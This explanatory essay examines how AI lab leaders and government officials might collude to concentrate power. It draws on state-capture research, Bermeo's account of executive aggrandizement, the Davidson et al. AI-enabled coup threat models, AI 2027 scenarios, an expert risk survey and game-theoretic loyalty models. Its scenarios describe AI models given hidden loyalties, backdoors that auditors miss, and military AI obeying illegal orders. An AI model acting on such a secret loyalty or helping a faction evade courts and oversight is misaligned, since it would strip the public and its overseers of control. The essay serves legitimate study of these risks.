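# Collusion between AI company leaders and government officials to concentrate power

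## What counts as collusion, and what each side has to offer

Leading AI companies can offer national governments models that few others can build, and governments can offer contracts, legal permission, secrecy and force in return. Most dealings between the two are lawful, and many are useful. Collusion means a concealed or unaccountable exchange in which company insiders and officials increase each other's power by avoiding the checks on both. The relevant companies are AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which develop the most capable models. The main party in government is the political executive, meaning the head of government and the senior officials who answer to that person.

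US federal criminal law has no offense called "collusion." Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US election, instead asked whether the Trump campaign had coordinated with the Russian government. He took coordination to require an agreement, tacit or express, according to the passage of his report reproduced in emptywheel's *Mueller's Language about Collusion, Coordination, and Conspiracy* (2019). Mueller found that the Russian government expected to gain from a Trump presidency, and that the campaign expected to gain from the information Russia stole and released. The investigation still did not establish a conspiracy, as PolitiFact's *Mueller report* recounts. Two parties can know they want the same thing and benefit from each other's acts without having agreed on anything, and AI labs and officials are often in that position.

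The criminological concept of state-corporate crime comes closer. *The origins and development of the concept and theory of state-corporate crime* (Kramer, Michalowski and Kauzlarich, 2002) defines it as criminal acts that occur when a governing institution pursues a goal in direct cooperation with a business. That definition is too narrow here, because a head of government and an AI lab could dismantle many checks on power without breaking a law.

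### Three tests

An arrangement counts as collusion only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Each side gives the other something of value, and gives it because of what it expects back. Nobody has to say so aloud, but overlapping interests are not enough.
2. The people entitled to check the exchange either do not know about it or cannot stop it. For a lab these are mainly directors and shareholders; for an official they are legislators, courts, auditors and voters. A deal announced at a press conference can still meet this condition, if nobody outside it has any means of review.
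3. Both sides come out more powerful and harder to restrain. A bribe that makes an official richer and leaves every court and board as strong as before is corruption of an older kind.

The test for collusion is whether checks on power were lost, rather than whether the public was harmed, mostly because people cannot agree on what the public interest in AI is. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 14 distinct goals for AI regulation from 17 interviews with policy experts. It is probably easier to establish whether a court could review a decision, or whether a board knew of it.

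Lobbying, ordinary procurement, nationalization and coercion can look like collusion, but they are different. Lobbying is an attempt to persuade and need not involve a trade. For example, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) describes how Google and OpenAI formally asked the Trump administration to relax copyright restrictions on AI training data. Ordinary procurement is an exchange, but outsiders can inspect it, as when a ministry buys chatbot licenses through open bidding at a published price. Nationalization gives the state control of a company openly and usually against its owners' wishes, as would happen if a legislature voted to buy out a lab's shareholders. In coercion, only one side has a choice, as when a minister threatens to ban a lab's products unless it hands over its customers' messages.

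Regulatory capture needs more care because the term covers so much. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), includes any process by which special interests affect state intervention. Wei and colleagues require both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about through particular mechanisms. A regulator can meet both conditions in good faith. It may have nobody else to ask about a fast-moving technology, or its staff may have absorbed the industry's outlook. *State Capture* (Saunders and Malone, 2025), a guide for the intergovernmental organization International IDEA, offers the example of the South Korean shipping industry, which used to give senior posts to retired officials. Some observers blame this practice for the regulatory failures behind the Sewol ferry disaster of April 2014.

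State capture is the established concept closest to collusion. The term dates from the 1990s, when it described private firms buying favorable rules from officials in post-communist countries. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000), in *Seize the state, seize the day*, called the result a "capture economy". Later writers no longer assumed that the captors were always outside the state. According to a 2022 analysis summarized by Saunders and Malone, collaborators inside and outside South Africa's public institutions conspired to redirect public resources to themselves and gain control of the political order so as to secure future power. The worry about AI labs is very similar, with AI capability in place of public resources.

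One category can also turn into another over time. A lab that gives in to a threat in March may, by November, enjoy protection from its competitors and no longer want the threat to go away. Coercion has then become collusion, and there may be no meeting or memo that shows when.

### What passes between them

*Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* starts from George Stigler's description of the state as a "potential resource or threat to every industry". Stigler was the economist whose 1971 article founded the theory of regulatory capture. AI labs are unusual in that they are also a potential resource or threat to whoever governs. Singh and Reuel's framework covers both directions, sorting the actions of states and AI firms by whether they strengthen or weaken the other party. But their examples of mutual strengthening come from different countries. They use the Chinese company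 DeepSeek to illustrate a firm that bolsters a state, and the second Trump administration to illustrate a state that bolsters firms. The framework is therefore a good inventory of what the two sides could exchange, but it isn't evidence that any exchange has taken place.

A lab can offer officials:

- early or exclusive use of its models, including ones it has not released, for surveillance, cyber operations, propaganda or political strategy;
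- engineers who can set up and run those systems, so that the official depends less on civil servants who might object;
- data, above all what users type into chatbots;
- political money, for campaigns or for groups allied with them;
- silence about what the officials use the models for.

Officials can offer a lab:

- contracts and subsidies, and priority access to chips, electricity and computing power;
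- exemptions from rules that bind its competitors;
- protection from rivals, for instance by delaying a competitor's product, and from courts, by dropping or blocking cases;
- secrecy, including classification, the legal restriction of information to cleared people with an official need to know it;
- the use of force, through police, prosecutors or the military.

Some of what each side offers is available elsewhere. Any rich industry can supply political money, and private investors can at least partly replace a government contract. But there is no substitute for the lab's most capable models or for the government's legal secrecy and force. Trading those should worry people more than donations do, even though donations are much easier to trace.

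The models' value depends on what they can do and who else has them. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three US companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and found new results in cryptography, and it writes most of the code at the leading labs. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released. A lab could therefore privately offer an official a head start, probably of months, over rivals, overseers and the public.

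A gap of a few months could cover an election campaign or a constitutional dispute, and it may grow. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how a small group might seize a state using AI in place of human supporters, argues that once AI outperforms human experts at AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals. It adds that company chiefs or officials could demand exclusive access to the newest capabilities on grounds of security or productivity. Part of the difficulty is that both grounds can be sound. For example, restricting a model that finds software vulnerabilities to a few trusted people is the obvious way to keep it from criminals.

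### Executive aggrandizement

An official could use such help to stage a coup or to take a slower route that has become more common, which the political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). Elected leaders weaken the checks on their office one at a time, through institutional changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge them. The leader stays in office, and the changes go through legal channels: referendums, constitutional assemblies, or courts and legislatures in which the leader's supporters have won control. For Bermeo, the defining feature is that each change either goes to a vote of some kind or comes from a lawful order by someone who won a free election, so the leader can present it as the will of the voters. In an executive coup, by contrast, an elected leader suspends the constitution outright. Bermeo counts five executive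 coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

Turkey is one of her main examples. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years. In a 2010 referendum, voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Another law allowed the national intelligence service to collect information from "any entity in Turkey" without asking a judge. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed President Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly, which then sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its functions.

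Turkish media outlets often belonged to holding companies that depended on government contracts, and more than eighty journalists lost their jobs during the Gezi Park protests of 2013. Bermeo presents this as pressure on journalists, who had to choose between speaking freely and staying employed. The government may have pressured the owners through their other businesses, or the owners may have restrained their newsrooms in exchange for public works contracts. The contracts and dismissals are consistent with either explanation.

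Aggrandizement matters for AI because a lab could assist it without helping anyone take power by force. The lab could analyze data that a new law had made available, draft the next law, or do the work of officials who had resigned, and each could be a lawful service to an elected government. Opposition tends to come late. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman 2021) attributes backsliding to polarization, rulers' control of the legislature, and the incremental character of the abuses, which divides and disorients opponents. Bermeo also points out that a bad purpose behind an institutional change is hard to prove, since established democracies regularly alter their election and communications laws.

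### The problem of studying hidden conduct

Successful collusion leaves no public record, or leaves one that looks like something else. Cases become known because a participant talked, a government fell, or a court forced the release of documents, and there is no reason to think those cases resemble the rest. They probably overrepresent schemes whose participants were careless or fell out with each other. It is also hard to estimate the total from the number of known cases, because ten exposed schemes could be half of twenty or one percent of a thousand.

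Even forms of industry influence milder than collusion are hard to study. Most information about them is not public, so Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. The interviews are almost three years old, however, and people outside the labs are poorly placed to rule out a private bargain.

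Careful readers can disagree about how to classify a company's dealings with government even when the facts are public. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which AI companies capture regulation, from lobbying and private meetings to bribery. Two researchers independently labeled each of 100 news articles. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped in part on 44, and had no mechanism in common on 35. One disagreement concerned the French lab Mistral, which had formed a partnership with Helsing, a German defense startup, reportedly to build closer ties with the German government. One annotator recorded economic coercion of the government and the other did not. The team dropped the label after deciding that coercion requires an explicit threat. Discussion settled most such disagreements, and the final count was 249 instances.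 These readers were trained, shared a codebook, and were looking for influence in general. Identifying collusion also requires judging what each side expected in return, and Singh and Reuel concede that they could not tell whether firms that weaken states do so on purpose.

It is just as easy to see collusion where there is none. If secrecy counts as a sign of guilt, then a lack of evidence seems to confirm the theory, and any defense contract can look like a conspiracy. Saunders and Malone warn that apparent state capture can be hard to distinguish from robust partisan politics or competitive business. They treat their warning signs, such as a revolving door between an agency and an industry, as reasons to investigate, not as proof. Some facts should also lower suspicion, such as open bidding, a court ruling against the arrangement that is obeyed, or an official asking a lab for something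 important and not getting it.

Direct observation is rare, so investigators have to combine several kinds of evidence, none of them sufficient alone. Scenarios lay out the steps an alliance would need and help identify the weak ones, but a scenario's plausibility doesn't show how likely it is. Formal models can show when one partner would do better to betray the other, provided the models' assumptions hold. History offers proven cases of communications companies that secretly served intelligence agencies and of firms that helped rulers take or keep power, but all of them involved older technology. With enough contracts to compare, statisticians can detect whether politically connected firms do better on average, but not whether a particular firm struck a deal. Legal analysis identifies who had the right to see an arrangement or stop it. Contracts and policy records establish the dates and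 terms, at least where the government publishes them. Experiments can test whether people and AI systems go along with wrongdoing, but at stakes far below those of governing a country.

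## Scenarios of an alliance between AI company leaders and heads of government

The most detailed account of how a few people could use AI to take over a country is an April 2025 report by Davidson and colleagues, published by the research institute Forethought. It mostly considers one power-seeker at a time, such as a company chief or a head of state. But a head of state already has much of what a company chief lacks, and vice versa, so comparing the two cases is a fairly good way to see what each would gain from an alliance.

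### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and the deputy attorney general both resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate.

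A coup doesn't need most of the army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath, so in a crisis they back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the generals are with them, and hope nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army could succeed if everyone else believed the rest had already switched sides. Holding on to power afterwards takes more people. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because so much of society had stopped cooperating.

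According to Davidson and colleagues, AI could remove both needs if it outperformed top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. By 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, those chips could run the equivalent of between one million and ten billion workers. Even one million is more than the number of people in most countries' armed forces.

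### Loyalty and access

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the most capable models.

They illustrate open obedience, which they call singular loyalty, with a story about military robots. As tension with a rival power rises, officials hurry to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots will obey some illegal orders even though no one in the story was necessarily planning a coup. Such a rule is also hard to write, because the authorities disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis, and AI that reliably refused to help with a coup might be much less useful for other things.

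AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that runs it while working for someone else. It has to pursue that person's interests reliably and flexibly, so a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave on a few rare inputs would not count. Lab leaders are the people most likely to try to create secret loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced the lab's researchers with AI could tell that AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation could do the same to its successor, until the military was using one of them. Few humans would be around to notice, and outside auditors might have weaker AI than the lab they were auditing.

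Exclusive access could arise as fewer projects stay at the frontier and fewer people inside each project can use its best models. Rising costs tend to reduce the number of frontier projects, as would a government decision to merge the labs. AI that does AI research could matter more than either. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates that research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years did at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be like the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Inside a project, security rules would probably prevent most employees, but not the leaders, from using the best models.

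Some evidence suggests the number of projects may not shrink. In one dataset of the most expensive models, four groups trained such models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Davidson and colleagues report this evidence but think the reasons to expect concentration are stronger.

The risk factors also reinforce each other. A head of state with exclusive access to a sufficiently capable model could ask it how to get obedient AI into the army, and later ask which of the army's systems would cooperate with a coup.

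### What each partner lacks

A lab chief has exclusive access to the lab's models by default, since the lab builds them and decides who may use them. Controlling the army would be harder because no law entitles a chief executive to command troops. The AI's loyalty to the chief would therefore have to be secret, and Davidson told AXRP that this could go wrong in several ways. Someone might keep a copy of the model and test it five years later with a better method, or employees might go through the training data. A general-purpose model would also probably not control drones directly, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialized systems that all stayed under the chief's control, while military contractors checked the designs.

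A president, by contrast, can demand obedient military AI openly, as commander-in-chief, so there is no secret for anyone to discover. Davidson thinks current US law might permit this, although the Constitution is clearly designed to limit presidential control of the military. But the president lacks the models, and getting exclusive access to them would mean intervening heavily in a company's development work.

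A lab chief and a government official need much less to concentrate power together than either would alone. The official orders the armed forces and ministries to adopt the lab's models and decides whose instructions the models should follow. The lab trains them accordingly and gives the official's own advisers a stronger version than anybody else has. In return, the lab gets contracts, and the official may also make trouble for its competitors. The lab chief no longer needs to give the models a secret loyalty that survives years of testing, which would be the hardest part of acting alone, because the loyalty can be government policy. They have much less to hide, such as a line in the model's instructions about whose orders prevail, or a list of people whose use of the model nobody records, and either could be classified.

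This is an inference from two separate threat models, and nobody has observed such a bargain. The inference also leaves out the risk that one partner may reveal the plan or betray the other.

The alliance could seize power with or without autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues describe several military routes, including hacking autonomous weapons that the army already uses and rapidly building new ones. They also describe conventional coups and backsliding, in which AI helps with political strategy, propaganda and the search for legal weak points in constitutional safeguards. Such backsliding would be executive aggrandizement carried out with AI's help, and to outsiders the AI company's part in it would look like any other government software contract.

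### Scenarios with a joint project

In some scenarios the lab and the government join forces openly, for reasons that have nothing to do with a plot.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional lab called OpenBrain. In October 2027 the public learns from a leak that the lab's newest model may be working against its makers. The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain and setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model, and AI eventually takes over. In the other, the lab slows down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to transfer most of the computing power of competing US labs to OpenBrain. The lab gets its AI under control, which leaves the committee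 in charge of a system that could rule the world. A few members fantasize about using it to do so, and Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that a small group could make the AI secretly loyal to itself.

The committee starts out as a sensible check, since a government that learned of such a model would be negligent to do nothing. Yet the arrangement comes close to meeting the tests for collusion. The government gains a say over the model and the lab gains its competitors' computing power, so both become more powerful. The remaining test is whether anyone outside the committee can review its decisions. If its government members all answer to the president, a court or legislature would need a separate means of reviewing them.

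Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants something similar to happen on purpose. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have its own project to build superintelligence. The labs and the big cloud companies would join more or less voluntarily, through something like defense contracting, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner argues that no startup can keep such technology from Chinese spies, and that a chief executive with superintelligent AI would answer to hardly anyone, whereas a president faces elections, courts and a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries.

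That is a serious argument against leaving the labs to themselves. But elections and courts restrain a president largely because officials and soldiers respect them, and Aschenbrenner's project would build the AI that could replace those people.

Davidson and colleagues also describe a scenario that ends badly for the government. In 2030, it puts all frontier AI development under a fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces the human researchers with AI. Reeves comes to fear what the Pentagon will do with the technology, so he makes every later model secretly loyal to him. The military deploys these models, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House. As in the bargain described above, officials supply the authority and the access to the army, but Reeves keeps control of the AI they helped create.

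These scenarios are valuable because they show how ordinary the early steps look. Responding to a leak or protecting secrets from spies would be reasonable whether or not anyone had further plans.

### One project or several

Davidson and colleagues argue that a single centralized project would make a coup considerably more likely. No outsider would know enough to search its models for secret loyalties. The project's own audits would also be unreliable, because the AI doing the auditing might share the loyalty. The army and the ministries would depend on one supplier, so a flaw in its models would affect them all. A project without competitors would also have less reason to sell its best models, so those models would stay with the people in charge.

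The case for a single project is that it could reduce other dangers. With nobody to race against, it could spend more on safety, and one set of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) would be easier to guard than several. Davidson and colleagues accept this but still want governments to avoid centralization unless other risks make it necessary. If it does happen, they prefer a public-private partnership to nationalization, along with various safeguards. A partnership limits centralization, but it is also the arrangement in which company leaders and officials would find it easiest to trade favors, so much depends on who else can inspect the project.

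Davidson was less one-sided in the AXRP interview. Davidson argued that very little constrains the labs now and that no explicit check stops a president from demanding models without safety restrictions, so a carefully designed central project might be safer than the status quo. Davidson would still prefer several regulated projects.

Having just two labs might bring much of the benefit of having several. They could audit each other's models, and the army could let one lab's AI control a robot while the other's was able to shut it down. This works well against a lab chief acting alone, but less well if the danger comes from the government buying the AI, because a president can make the same demand of every lab. Davidson expects a few competing companies to be in quite a weak position when negotiating with the executive. If one refuses, another may agree, so having several labs could even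 make it easier for a power-seeking president to find a partner.

### Objections and replies

A president and the head of an AI company would be rivals as well as partners. Once the army's AI obeys the president, the president needs the company head much less. The company head can foresee this and may be tempted to keep a secret backdoor into the AI. Mutual suspicion could well prevent the deal. But the two could still form an alliance they don't expect to last, as long as each expects to benefit for a while. A court or board they weakened together would not automatically recover when the alliance ended.

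The leading labs are also only months apart, so an official who got a private head start from one lab would soon face opponents with similar tools from another. Davidson and colleagues reply that months could be worth years once AI research is fully automated. That reply relies on Davidson's 40 percent estimate, which is one researcher's judgment about a situation with no precedent. Officials could widen the gap more simply by restricting the lab's competitors on national security grounds, which they could do even with today's AI.

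Refusal by soldiers and lab staff is probably the best protection at the moment. Davidson told AXRP that US military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same. If a lab asked its staff to keep quiet about a coup, the news would get out. The counterargument is that AI will replace these people, but this holds only to the extent that AI can do their jobs. Officials and lab leaders can also prevent refusal by keeping people uninformed, since few engineers need to know what an official does with a model. Executive aggrandizement also often proceeds by lawful orders, which are harder to refuse.

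Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a different difficulty. Anyone who builds secretly loyal AI has learned that AI can hide its goals, and should wonder whether it is hiding some from them too. Filan suggested that even a one-in-twenty chance of this might deter a lab chief who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because the lab might have tests that it had never trained the AI to pass, and because a company willing to deploy a model anyway has already accepted most of the risk. He conceded that a plotter would probably have to spread the AI faster than would be cautious, which gives a worried lab chief some reason to stop.

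In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that all three of their risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than what existed then. AI has since covered part of that distance, but unevenly:

| Step | Does it need AI beyond that of late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Giving officials an unreleased model before anyone else has its equal | No. The leading labs already have such models, with a lead of perhaps months. |
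| Speeding up surveillance, propaganda and legal drafting | Mostly no, though people still have to direct and check the work. |
| Outmaneuvering opponents with far better political strategy | Probably. Davidson told AXRP that strategic planning would likely arrive later than coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. |
| Seizing an army's autonomous weapons by hacking | Partly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find and exploit software flaws by itself, but armies still rely mainly on human soldiers. |
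| Developing new models without a research staff | Yes. AI writes most of the leading labs' code, but people still supervise the research. |
| Planting a flexible secret loyalty that auditors miss | Yes, as far as is publicly known. Researchers have built models that hide a goal, but only simple ones. |
| Replacing soldiers and most civil servants | Yes, and for soldiers it also needs robots that nobody can yet build. |

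Most of the steps possible now would expand the leaders' power gradually. A military coup by a handful of people would still need several things that do not exist.

### What experts expect

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10 percent, and called the number "very made up". Davidson reasoned that a couple of the necessary steps might each be about 40 percent likely, which multiplies to 16 percent, then wondered whether the answer should be higher, since either a lab or the executive could be behind the coup.

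Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger group for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity only of those they claimed to know about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organizations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Eighty experts reported expertise in power centralization.

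Under business as usual, power centralization had a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, just behind the three risks tied at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18.0 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95 percent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8). Their estimate fell to 11 percent if pragmatic efforts were made. In a separate question open to the whole panel, 23.5 percent put power centralization among their three greatest concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent.

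The 18 percent figure is for a broad category, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so it is not the chance of a coup, let alone of collusion. In their comments, one expert pointed to the ten largest companies' share of the US stock market, and another to poorer countries' lack of AI resources. In the comment closest to describing an alliance, an expert imagined the three largest AI companies selling data to a government that uses it for surveillance.

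The scale is also a problem because it lists "authoritarian takeover" under severe harm, one level below catastrophic. Damage to democracy counts as catastrophic only if it amounts to global collapse or "authoritarian lock-in", but a financial loss of more than $100 billion also qualifies. An expert who expected a coup in one country might therefore have left it out of the catastrophic share, and another might have based that share on economic losses.

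There is no record of past cases to check the ratings against. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarize expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The confidence interval reflects variation among the experts, and the truth could lie well outside it. The panel may also lean towards pessimism: people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Since the participants saw each other's answers between rounds, their final ratings are not 272 independent opinions. The study is good evidence that many people who work on AI risk take concentrated power seriously, and that they expect modest precautions to leave more than half of the catastrophic risk in place. It does not corroborate Davidson's 10 percent, which is a guess about a different event.

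## Models of loyalty, betrayal and secrecy in small alliances

Social scientists have simple models of how rulers keep supporters loyal, when partners betray each other and how long a group can keep a secret. Nobody designed these models for AI companies, so the numbers worked out below are illustrations. They can show whether a change would strengthen or weaken an alliance between a president and the head of an AI lab, and roughly by how much, but not how likely such an alliance is.

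### What a ruler pays for loyalty

Selectorate theory explains a ruler's behavior by the number of people the ruler has to please. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) call the smallest group that can keep a leader in office the winning coalition (of size W). Its members come from the selectorate (of size S), which is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. In a modern democracy the selectorate is the electorate. In a one-party state it might be the party's members, with a few powerful people among them forming the winning coalition.

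The ruler can spend a budget on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private rewards for the coalition. Suppose $1,000 would buy a public good worth $20 to each citizen. A ruler who needs 10 supporters could instead pay them $100 each, which they would prefer. With 100 supporters, the payment falls to $10 each, less than the public good is worth to them. Government contracts can serve either purpose. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that the private benefit to defense contractors depends on whether a government invites public bids or gives the work to cronies.

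The ruler rarely has to hand over the whole budget, because a supporter who defects to a challenger takes a risk. The challenger may offer everything in order to win, but then picks a new coalition, and the defector has only a W/S chance of being in it. If the ruler spends only on private rewards, the full model reduces to a short formula for the payment that just keeps each supporter loyal:

payment = (B / W) × (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

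Here B is the budget, and δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is how much a supporter values a reward next year compared with the same reward now. The formula assumes that supporters are interchangeable, that they all get the same, and that none of them can tell in advance whether the challenger would keep them on. As an illustration, take a budget of $1,000 and δ = 0.9:

| Supporters needed (W) | Candidates for those places (S) | Payment to each | Ruler keeps |
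|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | $1.10 | $890 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $10 | $899 |
| 1 | 1,000 | $100 | $900 |
| 1 | 3 | $143 | $857 |
| 1 | 1 | $1,000 | $0 |

When W falls from 100 to 1 and S stays at 1,000, the payment to each supporter grows about ninetyfold, yet the ruler keeps slightly more. The one remaining supporter is still easy to replace. The ruler comes to depend on that supporter only when the possible replacements disappear too, as in the last two rows. In the extreme case, a lab whose model had no equal could demand everything, because any challenger to the ruler would also need that lab.

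AI could therefore both strengthen and weaken a ruler's position. It could reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that until now, even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security apparatus. But whoever controls the AI systems could be much harder to replace than a general. In the selectorate model, rulers prefer a large selectorate, while members of the coalition prefer a small one. By the same logic, a president would want several capable labs to choose from, while a lab chief would want to be the only supplier. Restrictions on competitors may be the favor a lab would value most, but a careful president should hesitate to grant them.

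The theory's statistical support is weaker than it first appeared. The same four political scientists tested it on data from many countries in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. Their measure of W is highly correlated with democracy, so the tests have to separate the two. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the book's method attributed the effects W shared with democracy entirely to W. When they controlled for democracy properly, 33 of 70 estimates lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some estimates were also far too large. The book concluded that people live nearly 13.5 years longer in countries with the largest coalitions than in those with the smallest, which was more than four times the corrected figure.

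Those failures concern the policies of whole countries, and the arithmetic of dividing a budget doesn't depend on them. A bigger problem here is the assumption that supporters have nothing to fall back on except a place in the next coalition. The head of an AI lab has money, staff and a valuable product whoever is president, and so has less to fear from defecting.

### When betrayal pays

Allies can also turn on each other, and game theorists usually study this as a repeated game. In each round, both partners receive R if they cooperate. A partner who betrays the other receives a larger payoff, T, once. Cooperation then ends for good, and each receives P per round, which is less than R. With δ again as the weight on the future, cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ), and betraying now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays if the first is at least as large as the second, which rearranges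 to:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Suppose R is 6 and P is 2. If betrayal yields 10, δ has to be at least 4/8, or 0.50. If betrayal yields 30, the threshold rises to 24/28, or about 0.86. If δ is the chance that the alliance survives another year of elections, scandals and other outside events, the partners would need to expect it to last two years on average in the first case and seven in the second, which is longer than a US presidential term.

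Advanced AI would probably raise T, since the partner who ended up controlling an obedient army would no longer have to share anything. The formula also assumes that the victim notices the betrayal immediately and can still retaliate, which makes cooperation look easier to sustain. If a lab chief's backdoor went unnoticed for three years, the betrayer would collect T three times, and the threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.79 (the cube root of 0.50). If the betrayer won outright, the end of cooperation would not hurt them, so P could be as high as R. The threshold would then be 1, which is too high for any realistic concern for the future to meet.

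Shared guilt, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If a falling-out would send both partners to prison, P might be −10 instead of 2, and the threshold drops to 0.60 even with T at 30. Each partner therefore has a reason to keep evidence against the other. That evidence might hold the alliance together for years, but it would also be especially useful to an investigator.

### Sharing power without a judge

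Unlike business partners, a ruler's allies have no higher authority to appeal to if the ruler cheats them. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik 2009) presents a model of dictatorship based on this problem. The ruler doesn't hold enough power to govern alone and needs allies to make up the difference. For example, a ruler who holds 30 percent of the power in a country and needs 50 percent has to recruit allies who together hold 20 percent. The ruler promises them a share of the proceeds, but in a crisis there is nothing to share. Because the ruler knows more about the government's affairs than the allies do, the ruler can claim a crisis that isn't happening.

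The allies can punish the ruler only by rebelling, and a rebellion fails unless enough of them join. Each ally must decide whether to join using private and slightly different information about what a challenger would offer. Secrecy also makes the allies suspect the ruler of cheating even when the ruler is honest. Boix and Svolik argue that politburos, governing councils and legislatures reduce these problems because regular meetings under known rules give the allies more information. This could explain why most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one political party.

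Power-sharing institutions last only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. When power shifts far enough towards the ruler, the ruler abandons these institutions. Boix and Svolik find support for this in the history of the Soviet Politburo and in data on when dictatorships have legislatures. But they could not measure the balance of power directly, so they used stand-ins such as how concentrated a country's exports were.

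Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, distinguishes contested dictatorships, where the ruler's allies can still threaten a coup, from established ones, where the ruler has become too strong for that. A lab chief who gave a president an obedient army would be helping to turn a contested dictatorship into an established one. The lab chief would then need some other threat, such as withholding the next model or telling the public. Svolik (2012) also separates the problem of sharing power with elites from that of controlling the masses. AI might make it easier to control the masses but harder to trust the remaining elites.

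Allies sometimes stay loyal to each other. Regimes that began as rebellions tend to be extremely durable, which Meng and Paine's *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* attributes to the years of fighting beforehand. Rebel leaders had to give their commanders real control to win battles, and this shared history made their later promises credible. A president and the head of an AI lab would seldom have a comparable history. Several years of profitable dealings might partly substitute for it, which is one reason an alliance could grow more easily out of ordinary contracts than out of a single secret meeting.

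### How many people can keep a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, calculates how long groups of different sizes could hide a plot. L is the chance that an insider has exposed the plot after t years, N is the number of people who know about it, and p is each person's chance of leaking in a year:

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year, and "exp" means e raised to the power that follows. The formula assumes that N stays constant, that people leak independently, and that one leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose the secret. It ignores discovery by outsiders.

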